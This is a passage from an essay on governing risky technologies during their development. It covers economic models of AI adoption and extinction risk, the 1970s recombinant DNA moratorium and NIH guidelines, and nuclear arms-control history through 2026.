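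Such a tax has to differ from sector to sector, and few governments know enough to set it. A single rate delays adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. It can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors that would do the most harm to society also bear the most harm themselves. Where they don't, a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses can do better, and combining the ban with a tax is better still. Acemoglu and Lensman see some support here for the European Union's approach of regulating AI by the risk of its intended use.

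Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more sceptical of taxes. Developers disagree about how dangerous their products are, and a regulator cannot see what each believes, so it cannot set the right tax. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or needs a controlled trial. If there is a trial, the regulator would use the results to release or withdraw the system.

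### When people learn only by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread. But the assumption makes waiting look more attractive, because delay doesn't slow learning, and it conflicts with the optimists' premise that people learn mostly by building and using technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he examines what changes if harms show up only through use.

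His model has two periods. Full use in the first reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, and partial use reveals it with a probability equal to the share of use. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, would do damage of 4 if harmful, and has a 28% chance of being harmful. A benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 times as much as one in the first. Full use in the first period then loses 0.12 on average (1 − 0.28 × 4), but the regulator learns whether to continue. The 72% chance that the technology is harmless, multiplied by a second-period benefit worth 0.9, adds 0.65. The total is 0.53, so the regulator should allow full use even though it expects a loss in the first period.

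If nobody can reverse adoption, full use has an expected loss of 0.23. The regulator does best to allow about 42% of full use, for a small expected gain of 0.03. Gans's general results compare first-period adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the damage on average, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How people learn of harms | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
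|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt some to learn |
| Through time alone | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

So the case for delay depends heavily on irreversibility. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for physical products and medicines but badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a trial in a few classrooms might show that AI demotivates students but miss the new forms of teaching that would develop later.

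Neither assumption fits every harm. Henderson warned about leaded petrol early, but traffic congestion is hard to study before many people drive. Gans's model can also understate the value of small trials, because it assumes that using a technology in 5% of cases gives only a 5% chance of finding the harm. A well-designed trial can often do much better, which strengthens the case for starting small.

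A companion paper, Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), models two competing versions of a technology, where people learn only about the versions they use. A regulator who bans one version early may lose a good technology without ever finding out whether the other is safer. Gans finds that making firms pay for the harm they cause often works better than early restrictions, because firms that expect to pay are more careful. But this requires a firm that can pay, so it is poorly suited to catastrophes.

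### When a quiet record is misleading

The belief equation treats every year without a disaster as evidence of safety. This is a mistake if the danger appears only above some level of capability. Bostrom makes the same objection to taking reassurance from humanity's good record with inventions. Suppose that half of the initial 10% risk in the worked example comes from hazards that no present version of the technology could cause. After 6.2 years without a disaster, the planner should still put the risk at 7.9%, compared with 5.6% in the original model. The estimate cannot fall below 5.3%, however many more safe years pass, until someone builds a more powerful version.

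*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to learn about a technology's risks. People can scale the technology up and see what happens, which may be irreversible, or hold it at its current scale and wait, which delays the benefits. A harm may take years to appear at a given scale, and when it does, it may change how people interpret earlier results. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far developers may scale the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in.

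The regulator in their model knows less than the firm, and the firm gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. If such a firm chooses to stay below the cap, it probably has a good reason, and its caution helps everyone else. The regulator therefore only needs to stop it going too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all such preferences it might have. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This is a strong argument for concurrent governance, but the proof does not establish where to set the cap, and a cap that is too high could still let a developer cross a dangerous threshold.

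It is also hard to time a pause well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development for safety research. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, but what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Waiting lets them study stronger models but leaves development unprotected until the pause begins. Waiting can be worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early findings would have become outdated, and even then the added danger can outweigh the gain.

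### Growth against the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, which is a poor way to measure extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) leaves out learning and asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his illustration, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Society should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

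The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the multiple rises slowly. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a standard but somewhat more cautious assumption, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should not start in either case.

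Society should accept more risk if AI could also lengthen lives, because lives are then part of the gain as well as the possible loss. In a second version of the model, society takes the risk only once, at the start. At the more cautious setting, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%.

I would not read these percentages as advice, and Jones says he made up the yearly risks. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. His model leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. It is most useful for showing that two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to continue.

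### Who looks for the harm

All of these models assume that information arrives, but somebody usually has to spend resources to get it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies whether firms or regulators should investigate a product's risks. A firm can investigate early, but this takes resources away from development and lowers its chance of success. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can then investigate, impose a fine if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

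Whichever of the regulator and the firm can investigate harms more cheaply should do most of the investigating. Figueroa and his co-authors suggest that this is the regulator in aerospace, where safety testing is well established, and the firm in digital platforms, which outsiders find hard to assess. But it is hard to get firms to do their share, because they are better off not investigating. If the regulator would allow a product whose harms are unknown, a firm that discovers a harm gets only a fine. If the regulator would ban such a product, evidence could prevent the ban, but the fines needed to make the regulator behave efficiently would take all the profit.

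Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a government may have to accept some bad decisions by the regulator to get firms to investigate the risks of their products. It could let the regulator ban products without proof of harm even when the expected harm is small, or cap fines when the expected harm is large. Competition makes each firm investigate less, though several firms together may still find more than a monopolist would. Their model covers products that are hard to modify once the harm is known, such as asbestos. Finding a fault early should cost a firm less if it can easily fix the product.

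## Recombinant DNA: research paused, then resumed under rules

In the 1970s, the biologists who had learned to move genes between species were also the first to warn about it. They stopped some of their experiments for about seven months and resumed under strict rules, which they relaxed as the feared harms did not appear. People often cite this as the best example of scientists governing a technology while they develop it.

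Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Researchers take a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, and cut it open with an enzyme. They splice in a piece of DNA from another organism and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new piece each time it divides. With the right gene, the bacterium can make a useful protein such as human insulin, but the early fear was that it might make something harmful.

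### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account of what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it wrote the rules.

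In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made splicing DNA much easier. Before they left, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and *Science* published their letter in September. Hardly anyone had foreseen the problem. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that David Baltimore, one of the biologists who led the response, knew of nobody who had predicted such a method.

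The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee's members published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The members also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, and some scientists thought it was unnecessary, but Grace concludes that everyone observed it.

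About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They argued a good deal. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions being proposed. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold the scientists liable if their work hurt someone, and suggested that the secretary of labor might write their rules. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. The next morning a large majority supported a sentence proposed by the British biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people voted against the final statement, which still ruled out some experiments.

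NIH's new committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules. Permanent rules took another sixteen months. In August 1975, 49 biologists complained that the committee's first draft was weaker than what had been agreed at Asilomar, according to Peterson (2010), *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. The committee tightened the draft in December. The guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

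### How the graded controls worked

The guidelines banned a few experiments. For the rest, they required stricter precautions as the estimated hazard rose. Each type of experiment needed a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations, and care not to create aerosols |
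| P3 | Lower air pressure in the whole laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, airlocks, and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

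Biological containment was the newer idea, and Brenner promoted it at Asilomar. Researchers could weaken a bacterium by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, or by making it sensitive to sunlight. If it escaped, it would probably die. The two kinds of containment reduced different parts of the risk:

chance of harm = chance of escape × chance of surviving outside × chance that a survivor is dangerous

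Nobody knew the last number, so the guidelines reduced the first two. With an EK2 strain, a leak of a million bacteria would leave a survivor about one time in a hundred. A leak of ten billion would leave about a hundred survivors, so it made sense for NIH to later require separate approval for some experiments using more than ten litres of culture.

The containment levels were largely guesses. Fredrickson describes scientists at Asilomar inventing frightening scenarios and then assigning containment rather arbitrarily. Some researchers learned that they would need high-containment laboratories, which were scarce. But the graded system let NIH move an experiment up or down a level without rewriting the rest of the rules.

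The guidelines were not law, but NIH could enforce them because it paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the work they supported. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that biologists were already used to taking guidance from NIH committees.

Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the rules, but most chose to comply. By 1983, Talbot reports, 51 of them had registered their safety committees with NIH, and firms had asked permission to make insulin and growth hormone on a large scale. Grace attributes this compliance to social pressure and strong commercial incentives, and says companies followed the rules more rigorously than most universities because they had more to spend on safety. That is encouraging, but it depended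 on firms wanting a good reputation, since NIH could not force them to comply.

### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. It also set up a procedure that let anyone propose further changes. NIH published each proposal for comment at least 30 days before a public meeting, the committee voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. From then on, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months.

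*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes what happened next. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Meanwhile Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee put a version of this out for comment, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan, and the guidelines stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Peterson's chronology ends with the request for comment, which gives the impression that the rules became voluntary.

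The precautions made it harder to learn how dangerous the research was because, as Fredrickson points out, the experiments that scientists had put off as too dangerous were the ones that could show whether they were dangerous. NIH therefore sponsored experiments to test the hazards. In 1977 a resident of Frederick, Maryland, sued to block one of these until NIH had written a full environmental impact statement, and a court did not allow the work until autumn 1978. This is the problem in Gans's model of learning through use, where a ban can prevent people from finding out whether it is necessary.

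### What the usual story leaves out

The familiar account ends with responsible scientists regulating themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on what history can teach people who want to govern AI, calls self-policing a small part of a much larger process. (It also has Asilomar extending the moratorium, although Fredrickson's record of the vote shows that the meeting ended it.)

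On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The city council then called for a halt to all P3 and P4 work while a review board studied it. The board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. In February the council made these recommendations law in an ordinance that also set up a city biohazards committee. Residents also obtained regular laboratory inspections.

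Cambridge then became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The essay partly credits the trust the board built. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, so it is safer to conclude only that local rules did not drive the industry away. The board is better evidence that people with no training can learn enough to make a sensible decision about a technical risk if they have months to do it.

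New York State, Maryland and several towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, also passed laws, according to Talbot. The National Library of Medicine's history, however, claims that no state or local controls became law.

Congress came close to legislating. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy had urged President Ford to make sure that all researchers followed the guidelines, and in 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the House or Senate floor.

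Researchers lobbied against these bills. In July 1977 *Science* published a resolution against restrictive legislation, signed by 173 attendees of that year's meeting of the conference that had raised the alarm in 1973. The American Society for Microbiology drew up nine principles that it wanted any law to follow. It is hard to say how much this lobbying mattered. Talbot attributes the bills' failure to disagreement over their contents. Berg, whom Grace interviewed, thought politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw the commercial prospects. The Falmouth findings also weakened the case for a law that summer.

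The lobbying makes the scientists look less selfless, and Grace notes that both participants and critics saw avoiding outside regulation as a large motive at Asilomar. But a law passed in 1977 would have reflected fears that were already out of date, and Congress would have struggled to amend it every three months. Without a law, however, private firms remained under no national obligation.

The same essay describes the polygraph, or lie detector, which had a control point in only one of the places where people used it, the courts. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, built an improved version in 1921. American courts soon refused to accept its results because scientists did not generally accept the method, but no comparable body could refuse on behalf of job applicants. By 1983, according to a government estimate, employers and others outside the federal government were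 giving more than a million tests a year, mainly to decide whom to hire.

### Whether Asilomar deserves its reputation

Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know whether it was a useful precedent for preparing for advanced AI. Grace finds that the scientists achieved their immediate aims. The moratorium held, the conference reached agreement, and laboratories followed the rules. It is less clear that they prevented any disaster, because the hazards turned out to be close to nonexistent.

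The precautions might not have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed. Containment that is good enough for an ordinary hazard may also be almost useless against a catastrophic one. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. These would halve the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if one escape would wreck civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

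The conference probably improved everyday laboratory safety. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson recalls them sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

Critics object to who attended the conference and what they could discuss. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking the conference to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. At the opening session Baltimore had ruled out discussion of biological weapons and of the genetic engineering of people, which became an issue again decades later with heritable gene editing. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, quoted by Grace, complained that the scientists considered only experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored commercial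 uses. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, disliked the meeting for a different reason, saying that people who disagreed were afraid to speak.

Berg and Baltimore reply that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may well be right, since 150 people were unlikely to settle the ethics of human genetics in four days. But leaving people out only postponed the argument. Fredrickson describes about five years of recriminations after Asilomar, and local hearings like those in Cambridge gave some of the people living near the laboratories a say.

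Another objection is that the case shows only that easy precautions could be dropped, because the danger was so small. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported no demonstrated hazard. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the participants by what they learned later. Given what they knew in 1975, it was reasonable to delay the research for a few months to think, though one case is not enough to distinguish good judgement from good luck.

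Dropping a precaution is also harder than the objection implies. Britain needed an Act of Parliament to free the motor car from rules written for steam engines, whereas NIH could exempt an experiment after a notice, a meeting and a vote. It is unclear from this case whether the same system could have become stricter, because the major revisions from 1978 to 1982 all loosened the rules. Grace has doubts that it could have. The scientists had careers at stake, and they tended to think that other people's experiments were risky but their own were safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had threatened his work.

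### Pathogen research and mirror bacteria

American policy on dangerous pathogens has also relied on control of funding. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused federal funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. More rules followed, and in July 2026 the government replaced them with a much broader policy. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could give a biological agent specified harmful properties with serious consequences for society. Doubtful cases go to an independent body for review. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

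Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the policy's wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Despite their faults, the 1976 guidelines specified fairly precisely what each experiment required. The new policy again does not cover most private research, and the government would need Congress to change that.

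Mirror bacteria are a harder problem because nobody has made one. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth almost always uses the same one of each pair. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had previously seen making one as a long-term goal, and they estimated that it was at least a decade away.

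The idea has gained support since then. In 2025 a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar marked fifty years since the original meeting. Participants signed a statement, quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could lead to regulation later. The American policy of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms, in a footnote quoted in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). But Huxiu reports that as of September 2026 no government had passed a law against making them, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

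Grace found no sign that anyone at Asilomar prepared for dangers fifteen or more years away. Scientists are trying to act about a decade early on mirror bacteria, and most of them want to continue work on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. They cannot simply repeat NIH's approach from the 1970s, when researchers could make a weakened organism, study it and relax the rules if nothing went wrong. The first mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall if it escaped, so any evidence for relaxing the rules would have to come from individual molecules, ordinary bacteria and theory.

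## Nuclear weapons: international control sought after the first bombs

A few physicists tried to hold back the research that led to the atomic bomb, thirty-five years before biologists paused their work on recombinant DNA. They failed, and so did a much bolder American proposal in 1946 to put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international ownership. Governments settled for narrower agreements and reached most of them only after the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads.

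### The physicists' attempts at restraint

Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that it might make a bomb possible, and in spring 1939 he urged his colleagues to stop publishing on it. Those who wanted credit for their discoveries refused. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Szilard then suggested that they submit their papers as usual, to establish who had found what. Editors would hold back the sensitive papers until it was safe to print them, and some journals agreed to do so.

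Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation of the danger, and pressed Moscow harder to act. But withholding results may also have slowed Germany. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Grace, who studied both Asilomar and Szilard, found that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best.

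The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted governments to be more open with each other. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate before an arms race began. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but that he had mainly given the impression that he might be a security risk.

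In June 1945 seven scientists working on the bomb project in Chicago, led by James Franck, made a similar case in the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could keep its lead for only a few years, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

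The first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, hardly applied here. Bohr and Franck foresaw the arms race, and in September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But the scientists lacked power, because in 1945 the government, which funded their work, wanted the bomb. NIH could later restrain biologists because it paid for their research.

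### The plans of 1946

After Hiroshima, radical ideas became respectable for a while. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants, led by Oppenheimer, wrote a detailed plan. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because if countries could run their own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each country meant to do with the material. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run all mining, refining and production of the materials for bombs. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could detect that much more easily than they could judge a country's intentions.

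The authority would also run reactors and do research, including research on weapons. It would license and inspect countries' civil reactors and supply them with "denatured" fuel, which experts at the time wrongly believed could not be used in a bomb. It would spread its own plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and each government seized what was on its soil, none would have a great advantage.

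President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan in several ways. Five days after he presented his version, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
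|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The authority owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The authority controls only dangerous activities; private firms may mine and refine | Countries keep their own plants but may not make bombs |
| Inspection | The authority licenses and inspects civil reactors | Similar, but starting with a survey of Soviet resources | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
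| Sanctions | Mainly the balance of plants among countries | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own law; the veto stays |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

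### Why the talks failed

Much of the dispute was about who would make concessions first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the Baruch Plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its atomic research and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both immediately, after which the United States could walk away having given up almost nothing. The sequence Gromyko proposed had the opposite fault, because the United States would destroy its bombs before it had any good way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

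Inspection was just as hard to agree on. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have found the Soviet sites that American bombers would need to hit. A deal required a level of access that would expose cheating without helping to guide an attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine one that would have satisfied both sides. The Soviet fear of attack had some basis. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually thought of as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war.

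Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In Washington, many officials expected a long American monopoly. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies might steal, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics had already been published. Baruch spent months attacking the Security Council veto, but the veto mattered little because other countries could go to war with a treaty violator whatever the Council decided.

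Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, any of which would have been enough, and that better policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They think a different result would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough equality of arms. This is plausible, but it rests on one case and mostly on American records. It is clearer that the talks did nothing to slow the buildup of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept working on them throughout, and the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, doubling on average at least every sixteen months.

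### Narrower agreements after frightening events

In October 1962 the Soviet Union's missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. Within a year they set up a direct line between their capitals and, with Britain, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout from earlier tests had already turned much of the public against testing. The negotiators had wanted to ban underground tests too, but these were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only those they could detect without sending inspectors.

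The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was an unequal bargain. The five nuclear powers it recognised promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while all other members gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the treaty took effect in 1970 and almost every state has signed it, though India, Israel and Pakistan have not. In a 2025 paper reviewed by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

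The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members keep their side of the bargain. Unlike the authority of 1946 it owns no mines or plants. Its safeguards work like an audit, in which each country declares its nuclear material and inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

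The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs, so inspectors cannot prove from measurements alone that nothing is missing. They also cannot find a secret plant by auditing declared material.

Governments tightened these rules after failures. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and in response the main exporters agreed on common limits to what they would sell. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme while under safeguards. The agency then drew up a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites. Concurrent governance requires such revisions, but each one came years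 after the programme that exposed the weakness.

The superpowers began to limit their own weapons in 1972, when they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. But the freeze did not cover warheads, and both sides responded by putting several on each missile. They did not sign treaties requiring deep cuts and on-site inspections until 1987 and 1991, as the Cold War was ending.

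### Fewer nuclear states than expected, and fewer warheads

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts at control succeeded. There were four at the time, and there are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

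The NPT deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Forecasts in the 1960s relied largely on which countries could build a bomb, and many of those had little reason to build one, some because they were under American or Soviet protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes, which an ally can do with or without a treaty.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use, about 9,745, is rising again.

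### The position in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the limits during negotiations, a decision Daryl Kimball criticizes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration wants China in any new agreement. China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), though Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000. China has traditionally replied that those two must make deep cuts first, so the governments disagree, as in 1946, about who should move first.

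The NPT's members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty and failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. Those attacks will give any government that fears inspection a recent example to cite. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed on much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The treaty remains in force, and its next review is in 2031.

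On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), set out no steps towards limits on weapons. In his own remarks, Xi Jinping left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, though it is unclear whether the omission is significant.

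### Good governance or good luck

A pessimist could say that the best chance of control came before the arms race, and that governments missed it. They then built tens of thousands of warheads and several times came close to using them. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five.

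An optimist can reply that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that few countries have built one, and that in every one of these incidents somebody stopped in time. The record deserves some weight, but it is weak evidence that the danger is low. If nuclear war had the same chance of starting every year, then

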